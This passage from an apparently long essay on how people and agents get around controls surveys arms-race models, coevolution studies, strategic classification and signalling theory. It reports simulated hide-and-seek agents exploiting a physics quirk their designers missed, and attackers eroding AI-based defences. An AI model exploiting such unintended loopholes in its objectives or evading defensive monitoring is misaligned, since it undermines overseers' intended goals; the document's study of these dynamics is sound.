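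Larger contests may not even cycle regularly. Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, used a model in which many players learn which of their many moves pay off. Play settles if players forget quickly and don't strongly favour what has worked before. If they remember well and strongly favour what has worked, play can become chaotic, and more players make this more likely. Kusnezov and Jones thought that hacking met these conditions. They described chaotic games as having no Nash equilibrium, but Nash's theorem guarantees one, which the players in their model fail to find. The model also assigns payoffs at random, whereas real hackers' payoffs may follow a pattern that makes their behaviour more predictable.

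### Adjusting a rule again and again

Controllers often set a rule, look at what happens and adjust the rule, without thinking of themselves as playing a game. A bank, for example, trains a program to predict which borrowers will default, applicants adapt to the program, and the bank retrains it on the new data. Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles. They called a rule performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

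They proved that repeated training converges on a single stable rule if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* is the most the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. *γ* is the least curvature the loss has as the rule changes, so a high value means the loss rises steeply as the rule moves away from the best one. *β* is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data changes. Each round of training multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so if that number is below 1, the distance shrinks toward zero.

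Take a company that sets each year's sales target at the average that staff reported the year before. With no target, staff would report 50. Each extra unit of target raises what they report by *e*, so

new target = 50 + *e* × old target

If *e* is 0.5 and the first target is 50, the targets run 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and approach 100. If *e* is 1.2, they run 50, 110, 182, 268.4 and keep growing. With the usual squared-error loss, *γ* and *β* are equal here, so the condition is that *e* is below 1, which means the staff respond to a change in the target by less than the change itself.

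Wiener's limit on the size of a correction was also 1, but there the errors alternated in direction, and a smaller correction would fix them. A smaller correction would also help a company whose staff get discouraged, so that *e* is −1.2. Starting from 30, the targets run 14, 33.2, 10.2, 37.8 and swing more and more widely. If the company moves only halfway to the new target each year, they run 22, 22.8 and soon settle at about 22.7. When *e* is 1.2, moving halfway slows the growth of the targets but doesn't stop it, because staff and company keep pushing each other in the same direction.

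Perdomo and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so a process that violates it may still settle. A stable rule is also not necessarily a good one. In the example with *e* at 0.5, the company's target and reported sales both end up at 100, so its predictions are perfect. But if staff meet the higher targets by inventing sales, the company is still selling only 50. Similarly, the exam board's higher pass mark was accurate only because qualified candidates had to fake. A controller who wants the best result has to take people's reactions into account when choosing the rule, rather than just correcting it until the numbers stop changing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under further conditions, the stable rule is close to the best one if people react weakly.

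### Richardson's arms race

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, described two countries that react to each other in much the same way. In *Arms and Insecurity*, published in 1960 after his death, he let *x* and *y* stand for the two countries' armaments and wrote their rates of change as

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *ny* + *h*

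The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. *m* and *n* measure how much the expense of its own weapons holds it back, which Richardson called fatigue. *g* and *h* are grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if neither had any weapons. The race settles from any starting point if

*mn* > *kl*

For the cycle to settle, the product of the two kinds of restraint must be greater than the product of the two reactions. Suppose that both countries are alike, each with a fatigue of 2 and a grievance of 10. The table shows where each country's armaments end up.

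| Reaction to the other's weapons | Level at which each country settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 20 |
| 1.9 | 100 |
| 2.1 | Never settles |

With a reaction of 1.9 the race is stable, but each country ends up with ten times as many weapons as it would with a reaction of 1. The extra weapons make neither country safer from the other. A contest can therefore converge and still use up enormous resources, and near the limit of stability a slight increase in mutual suspicion makes it much more expensive.

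Richardson fitted his equations to the 1909 to 1913 military spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The fit was very close, but a few annual figures are a weak test. The equations also leave out strategy, and Richardson said they described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### *The Adversarial Discount*

A recent model of computer security does let both sides think. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, an attacker and a defender each choose how much AI to deploy. We can write the odds of a successful break-in as

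odds = *O* × *H* / (1 + *E* × *D*)

*O* is what the odds would be if neither side used AI, and *D* is how much defence the defender deploys. *H* is the strength of the attack, and *E* is how effective each unit of defence is. When the attacker invests more, *H* rises and *E* falls. The fall in *E*, called the adversarial discount, happens because the attacker learns to evade the defences.

Suppose the odds of a break-in without AI are 1 to 4, a 20 per cent chance. If the attacker doubles the strength of the attack and *E* × *D* is 3, the chance is about 11 per cent. If the attacker also learns to evade half of the defence, *E* × *D* falls to 1.5 and the chance rises to about 17 per cent. Evasion removes more protection when the defender has deployed more, so defensive spending can encourage the attacker to invest as well.

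Bono proved that this arms race settles, whatever the two sides start with, if each side gradually moves its spending toward its best response to the other's current spending, the game has a single equilibrium, and neither side would ever want to spend an unlimited amount, since a break-in has limited value. Any region of starting points then shrinks as both sides adjust, so no path can loop forever. With only two quantities changing, a path that neither loops nor grows without limit has to settle.

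The assumption of a single equilibrium is the weakest part. Bono proved that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided extra attack spending brings diminishing returns and defences don't lose effectiveness too quickly. The proof doesn't cover equilibria in which one side invests nothing. If the game also has one of these, the outcome may depend on where the two sides started.

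Whether the cycle settles also depends on how gradually each side adjusts. Suppose each side closes a fraction *η* of the gap to its best response each round, and let *ρ* measure how strongly the two sides react to each other near equilibrium. Bono requires *η* to be below 2/(1 + *ρ*), but that limit is too high when the sides react strongly in opposite directions, so that the defender spends more when the attacker does, and the attacker spends less when the defender spends more. The correct limit is then 2/(1 + *ρ*²). If *ρ* is 3, for example, the limit is a fifth of the gap per round, rather than half. Organisations that review their security budgets once a year and change them drastically could overshoot indefinitely.

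Bono's model also includes defenders with many separate systems to protect. It compares how much one more unit of attack changes the risk with how much one more unit of defence does. Suppose that for a single system the attack has half as much effect as the defence. If the defender has ten systems, a fixed number of analysts and no way to use a warning from one system to protect another, the attack has five times as much effect as the defence. If every warning helps to protect all ten systems, the attack again has half as much effect. Even a little sharing helps a lot. If each warning is worth a tenth as much to the other systems as to the one it came from, the attack has about 2.6 times as much effect. These results depend on how the model assumes analysts' attention thins out, so they give a reason to share warnings but don't measure what sharing achieves.

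When attackers can erode defences easily, the race in Bono's model ends in what the paper calls a "costly steady state", in which both sides keep investing heavily. A simpler contest shows how wasteful this can be. Two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each side's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. In the stable equilibrium, each side spends 25 and wins half the time, so together they spend half the prize's value. They would also each win half the time if they spent 1, but then either could gain by spending more.

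A defender may also have to spend more every year just to keep the risk from rising. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, modelled attackers and defenders whose abilities both grow over time. Detection becomes less valuable as attackers improve, so defenders have to keep rebuilding it. Removing a dangerous capability from a system protects against that danger however skilled the attackers become.

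## Whether the cycle settles when new moves can be invented

The results about inspections, learning and arms races all assume a fixed list of moves, or fixed formulas for quantities such as the effectiveness of a defence. When somebody invents a move, the players are in a different game, and the old equilibrium may be a poor guide to it.

In the inspection game, the inspector checked 10 per cent of the time and the person violated 20 per cent of the time. Suppose someone invents a disguise that costs 20 and always fools an ordinary inspection. A disguised violation then earns 80 every time, which is more than complying earns, so nobody complies. Suppose the inspector later invents a thorough check that costs 20 rather than 10 and catches both disguised and undisguised violations. The table shows the equilibrium at each stage.

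| Newest move | Inspections | Open violations | Disguised violations | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | – | 80% |
| Disguise | 2% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Thorough check | 10% | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The thorough check doesn't bring violations back down to 20 per cent, because it costs twice as much as the ordinary one. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in each row, but it can't be used to predict whether another row will follow or what it would contain.

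Evolutionary biologists have studied contests like this for decades. Mutations keep producing new moves, and some organisms breed so fast that researchers can follow them for hundreds of generations.

### The Red Queen

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record of a group of related organisms, lineages that had existed for a long time seemed just as likely to die out in the next million years as newer ones. If they had been adapting to a fixed environment, the older ones should have been safer.

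Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also adapting (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). An improvement in one makes life harder for others, so all must keep changing just to keep up. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

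Palaeontologists have since questioned the fossil pattern. Even if it is real, other causes could produce it, since random disasters would also kill old and new species at the same rate. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, modelled a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. The model doesn't measure how often this happens in nature, but its results are a reason not to assume that rivals always keep each other adapting.

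The hypothesis also shows that a success rate reveals little about effort. A tax office that catches the same share of cheats every year may be facing the same tricks, or working harder each year against better ones.

### How an arms race can end

Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), listed four possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race. One side may drive the other to extinction, or may reach its own best state and thereby keep the other from reaching its best. Both may reach a state that suits them, as flowers and bees have, or the race may cycle without a stable end. In a passage quoted in *This Week's Citation Classic* (2008), they added that a runaway race might even hasten a lineage's extinction.

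They also proposed the "life-dinner principle", under which the side with more at stake evolves faster and is likely to get ahead. A rabbit, for example, runs for its life from a fox that risks only its dinner.

A second imbalance can work against the side with more at stake. Every living cuckoo descends from cuckoos that all fooled a host bird into raising them, while many of the host's ancestors never met a cuckoo. Cuckoos have therefore been under constant pressure to deceive hosts, which have been under only occasional pressure to notice. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle, and McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, describe a tug of war between the two principles.

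Controllers often resemble the host birds. An adviser who sells a single tax scheme may depend on it for a living, while the tax office has thousands of others to deal with. The office has far more money, but the adviser may still put more thought into that one scheme.

### Escalation and fluctuation

Biologists distinguish two patterns in which both sides keep changing. In escalation, both sides keep improving, so today's parasites can infect both current and earlier hosts. In fluctuation, parasites adapt to whichever hosts are common. Rare hosts then have an advantage until they become common themselves, so old types come back. The simulated spammers followed this second pattern when they dropped certain words and later returned to them.

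Researchers can tell the patterns apart by exposing hosts to parasites from different times. If the contest is escalating, parasites from later than the hosts should infect the most hosts, and parasites from earlier should infect the fewest. If it is fluctuating, parasites from about the same time as the hosts should infect the most.

The clearest laboratory example involves a bacterium from a sugar beet leaf and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria and bursts them open. Koskella and Brockhurst (2014), in *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, review experiments that followed the pair for about 450 bacterial generations. For the first 200 to 250 generations, a mutation that kept the phage out would spread through the bacteria, then a mutation that let it back in would spread through the phages, and the cycle would repeat. The bacteria came to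 resist more kinds of phage, and the phages came to infect more kinds of bacteria. This escalation then slowed and gave way to fluctuation.

*Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) attributes this shift to the growing drawbacks of broad resistance and broad infectivity. Bacteria resist phages by altering molecules on their surface, which then perform their other functions less well. Phages that can infect many kinds of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. Both sides still had new moves available. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports that universally resistant bacteria and universally infective phages appeared but did not take over.

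If the drawbacks of resistance explain the fluctuation, smaller drawbacks should mean less of it. Resistance handicaps bacteria less when they have plenty of food, and in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (2014), Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found less fluctuation with more nutrients. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because well-fed bacteria also live more densely and meet phages more often, which increases the pressure on both sides to improve.

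In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007) took two cores of mud from a shallow Belgian pond where water fleas live with a bacterium that stops them reproducing. Both species leave dormant stages in the mud. Each two-centimetre layer covers two to four years, and the oldest was at most about 39 years old. The researchers hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to revived parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

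| Parasites | Average share of water fleas infected |
|---|---|
| From the layer below (past) | 55% |
| From the same layer | 65% |
| From the layer above (future) | 57% |

The peak in the middle suggests fluctuation. Parasites from the same layer did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the overall effect only just reached statistical significance and was not significant in the smaller of the two experiments, which had only one parasite sample per layer.

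The parasites' ability to infect water fleas showed no net change over the whole period, but the parasites produced more and more spores and increasingly reduced the fertility of the fleas they infected. So a contest can fluctuate in one respect while escalating in another, and a controller who counts only successful attacks may miss the growing damage from each one.

The results also depend on how finely researchers divide up time. When Decaestecker and colleagues simulated the contest generation by generation, hosts were most susceptible to parasites from slightly later generations, because parasites need time to catch up with their hosts. Averaging over 11 generations, roughly as a layer of mud does, moved the peak in infectivity to parasites from the hosts' own time, and averaging over more generations flattened it. A researcher with only thick layers to study could conclude that neither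 side was changing.

### When one side pulls ahead

In older experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the race usually stopped after between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. The bacteria changed or lost the surface molecule that the phage attached to, and the phage never regained the ability to infect them. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that bacteria have a built-in advantage, because many different mutations can ruin an attachment site, but few let a phage attach to the altered site or to a new one. Koskella and Brockhurst accept this argument but note that some races last longer. They suspect that the *E. coli* strain and its phages had lived in laboratories for so long that they had few ways left to adapt.

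One of these contests restarted when a phage called lambda evolved the ability to enter bacteria through a different surface molecule. This happened in 24 of 96 populations, and a long race followed. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* describes a later experiment that started with already resistant bacteria, in which none of 12 phage populations evolved this ability. At the usual rate of one in four, that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. The phage apparently had to evolve first on hosts that were easier to infect.

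This suggests that a controller who starts with a strong defence may prevent inventions that a gradually improving defence would help to produce. However, the result comes from one phage, and a human attacker can practise elsewhere.

A race can also stop after a long escalation. Some newts on the Pacific coast of North America carry enough tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, to kill 10 to 20 people, yet garter snakes eat them. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, measured the poison in 383 newts from 28 places and compared it with the dose needed to slow the local snakes. They called a place mismatched if every local newt would leave an average snake crawling at more than 85 per cent of its normal speed, or if every one would leave it crawling at less than 15 per cent.

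Ten of the 28 places were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. In six of them the newts had little or no poison, and the race had probably never begun. In the other four, the most resistant snakes known lived alongside moderately to highly poisonous newts. At one of these sites, the snakes owe their extreme resistance to a change in a single amino acid of one protein. Once snakes are this resistant, a newt with slightly more poison than its neighbours still gets eaten, so natural selection no longer favours more poison.

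A snake that eats too poisonous a newt may die, so the stakes are less unequal than the life-dinner principle suggests. That principle seems to predict that the newts would win, since they are defending their lives. Hanifin and colleagues also considered whether the winning snakes might later lose their resistance, because resistance makes them slower. If this happened often, they would expect to find mismatched places with intermediate levels of poison and resistance, but they found none.

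Even where the two sides match, they may not have driven each other's changes. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, studied snakes and newts at nine sites in Washington and Oregon. The snakes' resistance had clearly adapted to the local newts. But relatedness among the newt populations was the best predictor of how poisonous the newts were, ahead of the snakes' resistance. Some of what looks like an arms race may be snakes adapting to differences among newts that arose for other reasons. Similarly, a tax code may grow longer as avoidance increases simply because both follow the growth of the economy.

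### Strategies that the designers missed

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). They rewarded one team for staying out of sight and the other for keeping the first in view. The agents could move, grip objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The agents learned by trial and error over hundreds of millions of games, with no reward for using the boxes and ramps around them.

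| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early on | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

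Baker and colleagues did not foresee box-riding, because they had expected the cycle to end once the ramps were locked. It worked because an agent could move itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so when it gripped the box it was standing on, the box moved too.

Nobody changed the rules during training, so mathematically all six strategies were available from the start. The designers knew every basic action but couldn't work through all the combinations, so a move they had overlooked had the same effect on them as one that hadn't existed. Tax lawyers often find new moves the same way, by combining well-known clauses into something the drafters never imagined.

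The last countermeasure also worked only partly. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

A more recent experiment used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs share one memory and compete to crash each other. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had a language model write and modify such programs, and kept the ones that performed best. They first evolved programs against each of 294 human-written opponents separately. Between them, the resulting programs beat or tied 96 per cent of the human-written programs, but a single program beat or tied only 28 per cent on average.

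They then ran 96 longer contests in which each new program had to fight the winners of earlier rounds. Over the rounds, programs did better against human-written opponents they had never met. Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. This convergence is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and if the trend continued, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the slowdown within a single run also comes from the setup, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opponents.

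When a new program had to beat only the latest winner, the runs contained many rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When it had to face as many as ten earlier winners, there were 77 per cent fewer cycles. The bacteria in the long experiment did not have to keep facing earlier phages. If a type of phage became rare, they could lose a resistance to it that reduced their fitness, and the phage could then return.

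Controllers forget as well. Volkswagen fooled American regulators with a trick that they had already caught lorry-engine makers using.

### Whether a finite set of rules can close every loophole

A controller cannot always write a test in advance that covers every new combination people might find. The American computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that there can be no perfect test for computer viruses, which he defined as programs that infect other programs. Cohen (1984) argued as follows in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

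Suppose a program *D* could always tell correctly whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program *P* that runs *D* on *P*, infects other programs if *D* classifies *P* as harmless, and does nothing if *D* classifies *P* as a virus. Either way *D* is wrong, so a detector that is always right can't exist.

The proof doesn't show that any single virus can escape every detector. Once defenders know about *P*, they can add it to a list, and the attacker has to write another program to defeat the new detector. The proof also doesn't show how often a good detector will fail on the viruses people actually write. And it assumes a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a complete check is possible in principle but would usually take far too long.

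The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A defender who accepts false alarms can block every program that hasn't been shown to be safe. The Rust compiler does something like this for memory errors, and so rejects some harmless programs. Cohen wrote that prevention might be infeasible "if widespread sharing is desired", which leaves open the option of sharing less. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), presents defensive schemes alongside the impossibility results.

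A law that banned everything would have no loopholes, so mathematics can't have proved that every legal code has them. Medicines regulators use a milder version of such a ban. They forbid the sale of any new drug until they have approved it, so a company can't escape the rule by inventing a drug nobody had thought of. The company can still try to game the trials on which approval depends.

Laws also differ from programs in that a judge can consider what a rule is for. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. The drafters didn't need to settle every case, because a court could do so later. But people can't always know beforehand whether the court will allow what they are doing.

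A finite set of rules can therefore close every loophole if it forbids enough or leaves enough to somebody's judgment. Rule-makers usually don't go nearly that far, because they also want people to be free to do useful things nobody has thought of yet.

### Opponents who plan, bargain and make law

A mutation that is harmful now won't spread just because it might be useful in ten generations, which is probably why lambda needed easier hosts on the way to its new entrance. People can take steps that set them back at first, as Dennett's patient deceiver does by earning trust, so they can reach moves that would be unlikely to evolve. But controllers can plan too, as the Bombay government did with its snake rewards.

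People can also learn a trick from a stranger, so a tax scheme can spread through a whole profession in a few months. Most animals can only inherit an adaptation, though bacteria sometimes exchange genes. The bacteria's 250 generations of escalation are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many years a contest between banks and regulators will last.

The effect of limited resources carries over much better, because it doesn't depend on genes or foresight. An airport that checked for every method ever used to attack an aircraft would be very slow. If it drops an old check to save time, attackers have a reason to try the old method again. When defenders can't guard against everything, some old tricks are likely to return, even if nobody invents a new one.

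Governments can sometimes agree to stop, unlike newts and snakes. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against missiles, partly because each expected a better defence to make the other build more missiles. The treaty held for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Flowers and bees came to benefit each other without negotiating, but only because each had something the other needed. Negotiators can make deals between parties that have little in common except the harm the race does to them.

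Lawmakers can also change what each side stands to gain, or abolish the control, as Congress did with the caps on deposit interest. Snakes have no comparable way to remove the poison of the newts they eat. The people under a rule can try to change it too, and this may be their most effective move. European carmakers did this when they obtained a generous allowance in the road test. A company that gets the rule it wants has no need to circumvent it, so the contest may look settled because everyone is complying.

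## Designs that slow or end the cycle

If a controller chooses a rule that people can satisfy most easily by doing what the controller wants, they have less reason to look for a way around it. They may still care only about their score, but they will raise it by improving.

### Making improvement the easiest way to score

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when such a rule exists. In its main example, a teacher marks a test and homework and wants students to study. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both marks. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying answers from the internet adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Studying raises either mark more slowly, but the student cares about the final grade. The table shows how many points an hour of each activity adds to that grade.

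| Weight of the test in the grade | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

Studying is the best way to raise the grade as long as the test counts for between a third and two thirds of it, because studying improves both the test and homework marks. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggested that review sites could use the same idea. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to turn up, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers, so a site that ranks restaurants on both gives them more reason to cook well.

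No weighting of the marks can make studying the best choice if cheating is too easy. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each of two marks, while an hour of cheating adds 5 points to one and an hour of copying adds 5 to the other. A student could then replace the hour of study with 24 minutes of each and save 12 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, in their model, a simple weighted sum of the marks works whenever no such swap saves effort. The teacher could add an oral exam that studying helps with equally. If faking that also earned 5 points an hour, faking all three marks would take 72 minutes, which is longer than the hour of study.

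Students can defeat the design with one trick that raises every mark, such as paying someone else to take the whole course. The teacher also has to know how quickly each kind of effort earns points, and this rate may differ between students.

A harder problem is telling improvement from gaming. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. Applicants respond by contributing more. The company has encouraged improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute. Records showing that better programmers contribute more fit both explanations.

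Miller and colleagues proved that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires learning what causes what. Suppose a consultant could always produce such a rule or correctly say that none exists. A company could then ask for a rule that raises applicants' skill when they can change only their contributions. Such a rule exists exactly when contributions affect skill, so the consultant's answer would show whether they do. Settling that question generally requires experiments or other outside knowledge in addition to records. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always bring about some improvement.

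An incentive can work even if what it measures doesn't cause the desired result. A test score doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but a test still encourages learning if learning is the easiest way to raise the score. A reward that looks sensible can also fail. When an American laundry company gave awards for punctual attendance, some workers called in sick rather than arrive late and lose their eligibility, and workers who had already been punctual became less productive.

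Researchers have mostly studied these designs in theory. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) described the field as still "far from being applicable in real social settings". *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who don't fully understand the rule or what causes what. In a classroom, for example, a student who wrongly believes that copying works better than studying will copy.

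### Giving less weight to what people can fake

If a controller can't make improvement the easiest response, it can reduce the reward for faking. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) showed that a decision-maker using data that people can manipulate should commit to giving it less weight than its accuracy seems to justify.

Suppose a bank wants to estimate how reliable each applicant is, and can see a score based on their spending. The bank multiplies the score by a weight *w* to get its estimate. Applicants fake more when the score counts for more, so

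score = reliability + *w* × knack for faking

Measure everything from the average, and let reliability and the knack for faking vary equally and independently, each with a variance of 1. The bank's average squared error is then

error = (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first part is the error from giving real differences too little weight, and the second comes from faking.

| Weight on the score | Error | Weight that the resulting data would justify |
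|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Giving the score a weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody faked, but once people respond, it does no better than ignoring the score. If the bank keeps retraining on new data, its weights go 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and eventually settle at 0.68. That weight is stable, but the error is smallest at 0.59.

The bank needs discipline to keep the score's weight at 0.59, because an analyst who studies its records will correctly report that they support a weight of 0.74. If the bank follows this advice, applicants will fake more and the error will rise to about 0.37. The bank therefore needs some way to commit itself to 0.59, just as an inspector does better by committing to a rate of inspection.

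### The phone experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested a related method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya often use an applicant's phone records to decide on small loans. The researchers were not allowed to lend money, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them based on its predictions about them.

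In some weeks people received the same payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In others the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing texts were easier to change than calls, and people had more control over what they sent than over what they received. The ability to manipulate phone use also varied widely, and someone near the top found it about twice as easy as someone near the bottom.

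The researchers then compared two kinds of rule. The standard rule used whatever best predicted a trait, such as income, during the normal weeks. The adjusted rule allowed for how people would change their behavior in response to it. For income, both rules rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts, but the adjusted rule cut the penalty per text from about 0.4 to 0.1 cents. It also used evening texts, which were harder to manipulate, instead of incoming texts.

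In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, every participant received at least 50 shillings. Some people saw only the goal, while others also saw the exact formula and a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the traits.

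| Rule | Formula kept secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased the error by 23 per cent. Disclosing the adjusted formula kept the error within 9.3 per cent of the error under the secret standard formula. The difference between the two disclosed formulas is unlikely to be due to chance, although for income alone it was too small to be sure of.

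This is good evidence that a controller can predict some gaming and design for it. The rules predicted income poorly, because phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in it. Both rules also worked better when kept secret, so the adjusted rule is most useful to a controller who has to publish the formula or expects people to work it out.

The method depends on how hard each behaviour is to fake, which may change. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the 2020 version of the paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, explains that they asked focus groups for the best ways to change each behaviour and discussed these with participants, because people might find easier methods over time. This covers the tricks the groups thought of, but someone could still write a program that sends texts all night, so "robust", the word used in the later title, is a fairer description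 than "proof".

A lender might still do better this way than by waiting for people to game the formula and then retraining it. In one of the researchers' simulations, the retrained formula kept switching between relying heavily on an easily faked behaviour and nearly ignoring it. Its squared errors were hundreds of times larger than the adjusted rule's. A lender may also not need a long experiment to estimate how hard different behaviours are to fake. The researchers asked 171 people to guess. The guesses were rough, but using them would have improved the predictions of income and made little difference to those of intelligence.

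### Signals that cost cheats more

A controller can also ask for evidence that honest people can produce more easily than cheats can. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used this idea to explain why employers might value a diploma even if the course taught nothing useful.

Suppose employers would pay able workers 100 more than others but can't tell who is able. An able person needs to gain at least 25 to make a year of study worth the effort, and a less able person needs 50. If employers require one year, both kinds of people gain by studying, so a diploma doesn't show who is able. If they require three, an able person needs 75 and still studies, but a less able person needs 150 and doesn't. Any requirement between two and four years separates the two groups. If study took the same effort for everyone, no requirement would separate them, however long it was.

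Able workers in this example spend 75 to prove that they are able, like the qualified candidates who had to fake points to reach the exam board's higher pass mark. The signal also loses its value if someone finds a cheaper way to get it. If coaching cuts the cost for less able workers to 30 a year, three years cost them 90, and they will study too. Employers would have to ask for at least three years and four months to deter them, and able workers would pay for the longer course.

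In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of quality because it is a handicap. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all animal signals. In his view, a signal has to burden the animal that sends it, even wastefully, to be reliable. Many biologists accepted the principle after 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he said supported it.

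Penn and Számadó (2019) argued in *The Handicap Principle* that the principle is wrong and that Grafen's model never supported it. In the model, signals are honest because a slightly bigger signal reduces a weak male's fitness more than a strong male's. Each male chooses the size that suits his condition, so he invests efficiently rather than wasting anything. Penn and Számadó also pointed to theoretical work showing that a loss of fitness among honest signallers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, and that signals can stay honest because different kinds of signaller gain different amounts from being believed.

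A warranty shows how an honest signal can be cheap. Suppose customers will pay 20 more for a machine if the maker promises to refund 100 when it breaks. If 1 in 100 of a good maker's machines break, the promise costs 1 per machine and earns 20. If half of a bad maker's machines break, the promise costs 50 per machine and isn't worth making. The high cost of a false promise keeps the signal honest, and good makers never pay that cost. A warranty can still mislead customers if the seller plans to close the business before the claims arrive.

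Signals can be useful without being completely honest. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) simulated a game in which one animal signals that it needs help and another decides whether to give it. When both partly honest signals and handicaps (signals too burdensome to be worth faking) were possible, evolution was far more likely to produce the partly honest ones. A controller may similarly do better with a signal that is easy to send and that some people fake than with one that burdens everyone to keep out every cheat.

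### Deciding after people have acted

People subject to a detailed rule can study it before deciding what to do. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers set a rule, such as a speed limit of 50, in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of the decision to a court after the driver has acted.

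Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, pointed out that a rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply because courts and legal advisers must interpret it in each case. If a rule takes 1,000 units of work to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard takes 100 to write and 10 per case, the rule takes less work overall once there are more than 100 cases. Rules therefore suit common, similar cases, while standards suit rare or varied ones. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treated the amount of detail as a separate question, since a court can draw distinctions as fine as a legislature's.

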